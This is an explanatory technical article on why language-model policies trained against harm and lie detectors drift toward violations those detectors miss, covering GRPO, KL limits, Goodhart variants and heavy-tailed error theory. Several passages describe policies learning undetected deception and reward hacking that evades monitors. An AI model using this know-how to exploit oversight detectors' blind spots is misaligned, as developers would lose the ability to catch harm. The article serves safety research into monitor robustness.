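# Why optimized policies find the false negatives of safety detectors

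## What does it mean to train a policy against a safety detector?

A safety detector is a machine-learned classifier that scores the output of an AI model for harm or deception. Companies run detectors as filters between a language model and its users. Developers also use them in training, where the score helps decide which behaviour the model learns. Training a model against a detector means adjusting the model so that the detector flags its outputs less often. Developers hope this makes the model safer, but the model may go on producing harm of a kind that the detector does not flag.

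### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the answer a user sees is a random draw from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. During training, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The model before this round of training is the reference policy, and researchers measure change against it.

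A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of outputs from the current policy, scores them all and compares each output with its own group. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

advantage = (reward of the output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

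Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question during training. Groups in safety training can be smaller. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of a commercial detector named Jev, drew 8 outputs for each of 32 prompts at every step, or 76,800 outputs over 300 steps.

Suppose the reward is 1 for an output the detector passes and 0 for one it flags, and 6 outputs in a group of 8 pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passed output has an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged output has an advantage of −1.73. Now suppose one of the six passed outputs is harmful and the detector missed it. It receives the same +0.58 as the five harmless ones, so the update makes all six more likely. If all eight outputs pass, every advantage is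 zero and the group provides no training signal.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to select for a score, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the best score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and selection for the score gets stronger as n grows.

Both methods move the distribution of outputs away from the reference policy, and the usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. If a model gives a good and a bad answer equally often, best-of-2 sampling raises the share of good answers to three in four, a divergence of 0.13 nats. Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n sampling as log(n) − (n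 − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the example with two answers, the true divergence stays below 0.69 nats however large n becomes, because the most the model can do is give the good answer every time.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on this divergence, so that the policy maximizes

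reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty preserves abilities that the model already had and discourages it from chasing errors in the reward. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution of this problem: the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, an output with reward 1 gains a factor of 2.7 over an output with reward 0. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Optimization pressure is the general name for how strongly a procedure selects outputs for their score. A larger n or a smaller β means more of it.

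### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A detector's score is often a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every output that scores above it. An output is a violation if it is harmful or deceptive. Each output is either a violation or not, and either flagged or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which a detector scores 1,000 outputs.

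| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 caught violations | 10 missed violations | 100 |
| Harmless output | 9 false alarms | 891 correct passes | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of violations that the detector catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, 9 out of 900, or 1%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (90 + 891)/1,000, or 98.1%. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when violations are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the same outputs. All three figures depend on the collection of outputs as much as on the detector, and they could be quite different for a collection with other kinds of violation.

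Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activations. As they raised the permitted false alarm rate from 0 to 25%, the true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%. Developers tend to fix the false alarm rate first, since false alarms annoy users and take up reviewers' time, and that choice determines the rate of missed violations.

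The two errors need not be equally common. Lee and colleagues ran Jev on a test set with human labels and looked only at verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.93. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged no harmless ones. A detector's blind spot is the set of violations it passes with high confidence.

### Where a detector exerts pressure

The most direct way to use a detector is as the reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful prompts with one minus Jev's probability of harm or, in a variant, with 1 if that probability was below one half and 0 otherwise. A detector can also be used to subtract a penalty from the reward for another task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes two such penalties, a fixed deduction for every flagged output and a deduction proportional to the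 detector's score. The fixed deduction normally equalled the whole reward for a correct answer, with the flagging threshold set to give a false alarm rate of 5%.

A policy trained this way moves toward whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developer intended even where the detector is right. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small language model with a reward of 1 whenever the detector, Qwen3Guard, rated both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The developers then tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, using other models as judges instead of the detector it had trained on. With the model's thinking mode off, the safety rate rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The detector was right to rate refusals safe, but the reward had no term for being useful. When the developers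 added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and the safety rate was 86.5%.

A detector can instead be used in deployment as a filter between the model and the user, blocking what it flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for Claude models, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. A filter like this doesn't change the model's weights, but it does exert selection pressure if the system draws another output after blocking one, because drawing until something passes is much like best-of-n sampling with a yes-or-no score.

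Filters can also be used during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a procedure it calls screening, which excludes flagged outputs from the advantage calculation. Screening withholds reward for these outputs but, unlike a penalty, doesn't push the policy away from them. With either method, a violation that the detector misses stays in the group and can receive the full task reward.

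The least direct way for a detector to influence a policy is through the people or models that label the training data. In a scheme studied by Cundy and Gleave, careful, expensive labellers check a small part of the data, 5% in most of the experiments, and their verdicts are used to train a lie detector. Cheaper labellers, who prefer a deceptive answer if they don't notice the deception, then label the rest with the detector's help, and any response it flags goes to an expensive labeller for review. In the experiments, a simple rule stood in for the labellers. It valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so an undetected lie was preferred to a truthful answer about 73% of the time. For GRPO, the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these values and optimized the policy against that model. The lie detector was used only for labelling,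 but its misses still influenced the policy because the reward was based on the labels.

### Two vocabularies for the same error

Much of the evidence on flawed rewards comes from answer checkers, the programs or models that decide whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of their errors. Applying the findings to safety detectors requires translating the terms, because the two literatures use "positive" in opposite senses. A positive verdict from a checker means that the answer is right, while one from a detector means that the output is a violation. Cundy and Gleave, for example, count it as a false positive when their detector classes a truthful response as deceptive.

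| Event | In papers on checkers | In papers on detectors | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets through | False positive | False negative | Accepted error (checker), missed violation (detector) |
| A good output gets rejected | False negative | False positive | Rejected correct answer (checker), false alarm (detector) |

Gupta and Joshi report that one language model, used to check mathematical answers, had a false positive rate of 33.6%. In a detector's terms, these errors are false negatives, and the model caught only 66.4% of wrong answers. This difference in terms matters when applying advice from both literatures, because reducing a checker's false positives means fewer bad outputs could earn reward, while reducing a detector's false positives by raising its threshold means more could.

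### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A popular version holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A safety detector relies on such a regularity, because low scores go with harmless outputs on the data used to validate it. Training a policy to get low scores uses that regularity for control, so it may not hold for the trained policy's outputs.

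Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, distinguished four ways such a regularity can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them in more detail.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the loss that occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If a harm detector's scores contain random error, the lowest-scoring of 64 outputs probably ranks there partly because the error lowered its score, so on average it will be more harmful than its score indicates.

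*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A harm detector trained on ordinary conversations may give very low scores to text unlike any of them, whether or not the text is harmful.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. If harmless answers in the detector's data happened to be short, a developer could lower the harm scores by shortening all answers without making them less harmful.

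*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when an agent whose goals differ from the designer's makes the designer's measure fail. For example, a sales assistant that is rewarded for closing deals and penalized when a detector flags deception may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Many writers apply the term even if the policy does not intend to deceive anyone, though this usage is open to dispute.

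These mechanisms often operate together. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that they tend to appear in sequence as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A test under weak optimization pressure could therefore show only the mildest of them. The mechanisms also need different remedies. A developer who knows how noisy a detector is can, in principle, correct for regressional error, but that correction offers little protection against a policy that has learned where the detector fails. When a detector that was accurate on its validation data loses that accuracy as a policy trains against it, the developer therefore needs to know which kind of Goodhart failure explains the loss.

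## Why can an accurate detector fail once a policy is optimized against it?

A detector's validation accuracy is an average over one set of labelled outputs, usually drawn from the reference policy or from other models. Training a policy against the detector makes outputs more common when the detector scores them well. The detector still gives any particular output the same verdict, but its accuracy may be much lower on the outputs the policy now produces. This is a distribution shift caused by the policy's own training.

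### The same errors at different frequencies

Suppose 2% of the reference policy's outputs are violations, and a detector catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the detector misses 100 of the 2,000 violations and flags 980 of the 98,000 harmless outputs. That is 1,080 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 98.9%, and 1 output in 1,000 is a missed violation.

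Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. Let e(y) equal 1 if y is a missed violation and 0 otherwise. Then

missed-violation rate under π = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)] × e(y)

The last expression is an average over the reference policy's outputs, with each missed violation weighted by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The new rate is therefore the old rate times the average of this ratio among missed violations. The rate stays at 1 in 1,000 if training leaves missed violations as likely as before, but rises to half of all outputs if training makes them 500 times as likely on average. The same identity holds for false alarms and caught violations, as long as the reference policy gives some probability to every output that the new policy can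 produce.

Accuracy and the true positive rate can move in opposite directions under such reweighting. Suppose a policy stops producing anything the detector flags and keeps its other outputs in their old proportions. This is the ideal solution for a pass-or-flag reward with a weak KL penalty. Of every 97,120 outputs that remain, 100 are missed violations, so accuracy rises to 99.9%. The true positive rate falls from 95% to zero because the detector misses all the remaining violations. Hardly any more harm gets through than before, and the divergence from the reference policy is only 0.03 nats. If a policy instead makes missed violations half of its outputs and keeps the rest in proportion, accuracy drops to 49.5% and the true positive rate to 1.9%. The true positive rate is close to zero in both cases, so a developer also has to look at the amount of missed harm to tell them apart.

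### How little divergence a rare error needs

The protection from a limit on KL divergence depends on the smallest divergence that can raise the share of missed violations from p to a larger share q.

Divide all outputs into missed violations and everything else. The cheapest way to reach q multiplies the probability of every missed violation by the same factor, q/p, and that of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Any unevenness within either group adds divergence without changing the share. Since the KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios under the new policy, the minimum is

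least KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, p is 0.001. To make missed violations half of all outputs, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) = 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats.

| Share of missed violations under the new policy | Least KL if they start at 1 in 1,000 | Least KL if they start at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 nats | 0.036 nats |
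| 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.60 nats |
| 50% | 2.76 nats | 3.91 nats |
| 100% | 6.91 nats | 9.21 nats |

A detector that misses a tenth as many violations would be a large improvement in validation, yet it adds only 1.15 nats to the KL divergence needed to reach an error rate of one half. This is because the error rate depends on the probability ratios, while the KL divergence depends on their logarithms. A ratio of 500 multiplies the error rate by 500, but its logarithm is only 6.2.

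Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a divergence of about 5.9 nats by the standard formula, more than twice the 2.76 nats above. A batch of 1,000 reference outputs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of containing at least one missed violation. If the detector gave missed violations its best scores, the procedure would select one whenever the batch contained one, so 63% of final answers would be missed violations. If the detector scored them no better than other passed outputs, only about 1 final answer in 1,000 would be a missed violation. The divergence is the same in both cases if the scores have no ties, so a developer can't use it to determine which case applies.

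Some training runs stay far below these figures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme to models of up to 405 billion parameters and held the divergence close to 0.15 nats. If this is the divergence between whole responses, it would still allow missed violations to rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Averaging over prompts can also hide a larger change on a few of them. If missed violations rose to half of a policy's answers on 1% of prompts, and nothing changed on the others, the average divergence would be only 0.03 nats.

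These numbers are minimums, and they don't predict what training will do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. It also reports that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain in reward. In a run that reaches 3 nats, nearly all of the divergence may come from changes in style or from the policy becoming genuinely safer, but the KL limit alone doesn't rule out that it comes from violations the detector misses.

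Capping how much more likely any output can become limits how often an optimized policy can produce violations the detector misses. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which samples at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution. No output becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before, so an average error of c under the trusted distribution can grow to at most c/f. If the reference policy is the trusted distribution and f is 1%, missed violations can rise from 0.1% to at most 10% of outputs. This limit holds even though the divergence from the reference policy is ln(100), or 4.6 nats, which is more than the 2.76 nats at which a policy without the cap could reach 50%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee because it makes no output more than n times as likely, but in this example the bound reaches 100% at n = 1,000.

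### Outputs the validation data never contained

If a developer knows both policies' probabilities, it seems they could use the reweighting identity to predict the new error rate from old data, by weighting each validation output by its probability ratio and recomputing the average. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applied this idea to reward models, which learn to predict human preferences from pairs of responses. When a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses may not be the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model at intervals on the same labelled pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy was more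 likely to produce. In their summarization and chatbot experiments, this led to better policies than standard training.

Their analysis also indicates the method's limits. The bound they prove on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight. Part of the bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled pairs, so keeping that part constant while the largest weight grows from 1 to 500 would take 250,000 times as many pairs. Rare errors make the problem worse. A validation set of 1,000 outputs from the example has a 37% chance of containing no missed violations, which would make the reweighted estimate zero for every policy. Even if a set of 10,000 outputs contained none, a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would still be plausible, and 3.4 nats would be enough to raise that rate to one half.

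Ackermann and colleagues note that language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so reweighting formally covers everything a model can do. In practice, an output that appeared in the validation data and became more common is very different from one so improbable that no validation set would have contained it. Suppose a type of output has a reference probability of one in a billion. Sampling 60,000 outputs and keeping the best would almost never find it. Reinforcement learning could, because each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have already changed. A divergence of 9.7 nats from the reference policy would be enough to make this type half of all outputs.

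Failures on such unfamiliar outputs are cases of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms.

*Model insufficiency* means that the learned relation is an approximation that omits terms that were small in the data but become important elsewhere, as when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which the longer answer was always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained on those scores keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

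In a *change of regime*, the relation itself is different in the new region, even if the detector learned the correct one for the old region. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A lie detector that reads a model's internal activations may have a similar problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that these activations may differ between processing a lie someone else wrote and producing one. A detector that learned only from other people's lies could therefore be right about all of them and still fail on the model's own.

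A more flexible detector, or more data from the observed range, can reduce model insufficiency, at least if the true relation is the same inside and outside that range. Neither helps with a change of regime, which requires labelled examples from the new region. A developer who sees only that the detector has started to fail may not be able to tell which problem is responsible.

Gao and colleagues' experiments measured how this kind of failure develops. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and its verdicts on pairs of responses served as training data for smaller reward models, the largest of which had 3 billion. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as the true score. It rose at first and later fell, while the score under optimization kept rising. For best-of-n sampling,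 the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

with constants α and β that depended on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Under the formula, the true score peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the whole gain has vanished. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores held up for longer.

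Well-behaved random noise would slow the rise in the true score but wouldn't make it fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and didn't test it separately, and noise with heavier tails than they assumed could also contribute. A test under weak optimization can miss such a failure because, while d is small, βd is also small and the true score rises almost in a straight line.

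### How detectors and checkers fare as the outputs change

Studies of answer checkers provide much of the evidence that a fixed judge's accuracy depends on which model produced the outputs. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check solutions. Each checker saw a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and reasoned about the solution before giving a verdict. The test covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems.

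On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model. The same checker accepted 83% of wrong solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues counted only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. The checkers accepted correct solutions at a high rate throughout, and that rate rose slightly with stronger models, so a developer who looked only at correct solutions would have seen no problem.

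Stronger models seem to be harder to check because they make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models tend to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. When another language model examined the solutions, it found fewer of these errors as the solvers became stronger. A strong model that goes wrong early often reasons consistently from its mistake, so its solution looks sound. Using a better checker only partly solved the problem. With strong solvers, GPT-4o did little better than the small Qwen2.5-7B, and filtering with either raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

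This study compared separate models and did not follow a single policy through training. The two Qwen models may also have similarities that make one more likely to accept the other's mistakes, although nearly all of the checkers showed the same pattern. A larger policy also does not necessarily exploit a fixed reward more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their highest true score at almost the same divergence. Zhou and colleagues do show that an error rate measured on one model's mistakes can be badly wrong for another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this mathematically by giving each wrong answer its own chance of being accepted. It concludes that anyone measuring a checker should use mistakes made by the model it will judge, not artificial mistakes or another model's.

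Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for lie detectors. They used a simple linear classifier, with standard training data made up of truthful and deceptive answers written in advance by people or leading commercial models. On task data from the same source, the detector could catch 90% of lies while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers, for all models above 1 billion parameters. They then had the models under training write their own truthful and deceptive answers, and applied the same detector to these. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at the settings that caught the most lies, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

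The deterioration appeared as false alarms because the researchers set each threshold to reach a given true positive rate. A developer who fixes the false alarm rate instead, as many do, would see the same loss of accuracy as missed violations. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely solved the problem for the 70-billion-parameter model, where false alarms stayed low up to a true positive rate of 90%. But the researchers had prompted the model to lie in those answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues print three examples of lies told without such prompting. The detector's estimated probability of deception was between 0.09 and 0.16 for the lies and between 0.06 and 0.20 for the truthful alternatives. Three examples can't establish how often this happens, but a detector with scores like these couldn't usefully separate such lies from truthful answers at any threshold.

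The mismatch in these tests existed before reinforcement learning began, and the training made the detector only slightly worse. When Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted the detector to the trained policies' activations, the measured rate of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between runs. With the divergence held near 0.15 nats, the original detector worked about as well as the refitted one. This is reassuring for small updates, but it doesn't show what would happen at several nats.

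Direct measurements during training are scarcer, and their results are mixed. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as the policy it was judging improved. In another study, a language model judged whether medical answers met certain criteria. Among the criteria that a policy newly got credit for during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but a strong judge showed no such trend. In a third case, flawed programming tests let some wrong programs through, but the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi regard drift in accuracy as a hypothesis for checkers that compare an answer with a known correct one, because their main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose work involved neither reference answers nor reinforcement learning.

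Lee and colleagues studied Jev, a harm detector, by scoring every output of each training run with a second detector that played no part in the reward. In most runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently missed fell, but it made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Checks on a fixed set of outputs could not have revealed this. When the company behind Jev released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored outputs, and the two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of verdicts on each dataset. That agreement is good evidence about the update, but it is no evidence about the outputs a policy would learn to produce when trained against either version.

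## How much is lost when the detector's errors are only noise?

A detector's errors are random if nothing about an output, apart from whether it is a violation, makes an error more likely. "Random" here describes errors across different outputs, because a learned classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. A policy can benefit from a random error by luck, but it can't learn to produce one. Training against a detector with only random errors still loses something, and a developer can calculate how much. The calculation depends on whether the noise affects a score or reverses a verdict.

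### Noise added to a score

Suppose a detector gives each output a safety score equal to its true safety plus some noise. Both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, and the noise is independent of the true safety. The covariance between score and true safety is then simply the variance of true safety, because the noise contributes nothing to it. The variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, so

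expected true safety = score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If true safety has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8. An output with a score of 3 then has an expected true safety of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is expected noise. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it holds approximately for noise that isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.

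The loss looks smaller when compared with what a perfect detector could have achieved. In this example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an expected score of 3.62 and an expected true safety of 2.90. A detector without noise would have selected an output with an expected true safety of 3.24. The true safety is therefore 20% below the score but only 11% below the best achievable, and both percentages stay the same for any number of outputs. Even if the noise had as much variance as the true safety, selection would achieve 71% of the possible gain.

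With this kind of noise, expected true safety rises with the score at every level. When a developer selects more strictly, the outputs' true safety falls short of their scores, but it doesn't decrease.

### When the true score falls

Independent normal noise can't fully explain why a true score falls while the measured score is still rising. Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret the fall in their experiments, where a large reward model supplied the true score. They trained smaller reward models, the smallest with 3 million parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher true score, so the labels contained no random mistakes.

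The formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, described only best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

true score = d(α − β ln d)

This curve also rises and then falls. It peaks at about 14% of the divergence at which the whole gain has vanished, compared with 25% for best-of-n sampling. The smaller models' own scores rose roughly in proportion to d. If β were zero in either formula, the true score would also rise in proportion to d but less steeply, as the regressional formula predicts. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They also calculate that collecting fresh labels in several rounds would reduce the loss from β but not the regressional loss, assuming that α and β stay constant between rounds.

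One of their examples shows why this inference needs averages over many questions. The prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters preferred "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. Out of 100, it preferred a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 but which had a true score of −0.34. The tornado answer's high score may have come from bad luck or from some pattern that the small model rewards, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The averages show a sustained fall, which requires either such a pattern or noise that produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution would.

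### Why extreme errors matter

Suppose half of all outputs have a true safety of 1 and the other half have a true safety of 0. To score 10, a safer output needs an error of 9 and a less safe one needs an error of 10. The odds that an output with this score is one of the safer ones are therefore the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10. The table gives these odds for three kinds of noise. The first two have a variance of 0.25, and the third has a density that falls with the fourth power of the error.

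| Noise | Odds at a score of 3 | Odds at a score of 5 | Odds at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22,000 to 1 | 66 million to 1 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| Exponential | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Power law | 5.1 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

With normal noise, the evidence that an output is safe keeps getting stronger as its score rises. With exponential noise, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. With power-law noise, it eventually gets weaker, because an output needs a very large error to reach an extreme score, and safe and unsafe outputs are almost equally likely to get one. At a score of 100, the odds that an output is safe are only 1.04 to 1, so selecting for such scores is hardly better than choosing at random.

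El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, stronger selection raises the goal to a plateau, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law noise, the goal first rises and then falls back to 0.5, its average without any selection, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. The goal fell back even in an example they plotted where the noise's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the goal's, giving a correlation of about 0.99999 between the two before selection. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive if the noise has such extremes. A high correlation on validation data therefore offers little protection, because it mostly reflects ordinary outputs rather than the extreme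 ones that strong selection picks. The problem disappears if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't necessarily help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. They showed that a policy can then reach any average score at almost no cost in divergence. The construction has three steps:

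1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in the average score.
3. Scale down all other outputs in proportion.

The outputs above the threshold t have a total probability of c/t and score more than t each, so they contribute more than c to the average score. Suppose the desired gain c is 10 and the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy has to give these outputs 1% of its probability, for a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, 0.01% is enough, for a divergence of only 0.002 nats. All other outputs keep their relative proportions, so the policy is almost exactly as safe as before. With normal noise of variance 1, the same gain would take at least 50 nats, because extreme errors are much rarer.

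Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models that receive a reward for the finished text. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, because the score can rise without limit while the true value is no better than the reference policy's. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. They think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which could leave room for real improvement.

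More reassuringly, they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent, neither has heavy tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. The result requires independence, and an average error of zero at every level of safety is not enough. In one of their examples, errors occur only in outputs of middling quality, where they are normally distributed with mean zero. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs, because the best outputs have no errors to raise their scores. Stricter selection therefore can't keep raising the true value.

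To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger model also on 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal for the generated texts but were ambiguous for the random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to reliably include an extreme that occurs once in a million texts, and a long training run could reach one.

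Gao and colleagues observed a decline in the true score. This shouldn't happen if tails are as light as these measurements suggest and errors are independent of the true value, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true value. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they measured.

### Errors that depend on true safety

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For a normal goal and normal error with covariance c, the slope in the regressional formula becomes

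(Var(true) + c) / (Var(true) + Var(error) + 2c)

With c = 0 and the variances used earlier, the slope is again 0.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal, here safety, varies more than the error, which makes the slope always positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If safety has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then for each unit of safety lost, the error adds an average of 1.5 units to the score. The slope is −0.25, so expected safety falls as the score rises, even though both distributions are normal.

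Dependence and heavy tails together can be worse. In another of their examples, extreme errors are most common where the goal is lowest, and selecting for the score drives the goal to its minimum of zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found a similar case for a goal with no minimum, where the goal falls without limit even though the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal. The two papers use "strong" in different senses:

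| Error | True value as selection gets stronger | Term in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Term in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Exponential and independent, goal has a maximum | Stops rising below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Power law and independent, goal has a maximum | Rises, then returns to the average without selection | Strong | Weak |
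| Power law, most extreme where the goal is lowest | Falls to the minimum, or without limit if there is none | Infinite | Strong |

The last row no longer describes noise in the sense used here, because the error favours bad outputs.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Many detectors output a probability of harm, and a reward of one minus that probability can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because a policy can't get its whole gain from a few outputs with extreme rewards. To raise its average reward by 0.1 through missed violations, it has to increase their share of its outputs by at least 10 percentage points, which is much easier to notice than a change affecting 0.01% of outputs. The protection is lost if the developer, for example, converts the probability to log-odds, which have no upper bound. A harm probability of 1% then gives a score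 of 4.6, and one in a billion gives 20.7.

The errors in a bounded score also can't be fully independent of the score an output deserves. If a harmless output deserves the best possible score, or a violation deserves the worst, any error must move the score toward the other end of the scale. The straight line in the regressional formula must therefore fail near both ends.

If the detector only passes or flags outputs and its errors are random, the share of violations under best-of-n sampling levels off as n grows. In the earlier example, 100 of every 97,120 outputs that passed were violations. Best-of-n sampling approaches this share once nearly every batch contains an output that passes.

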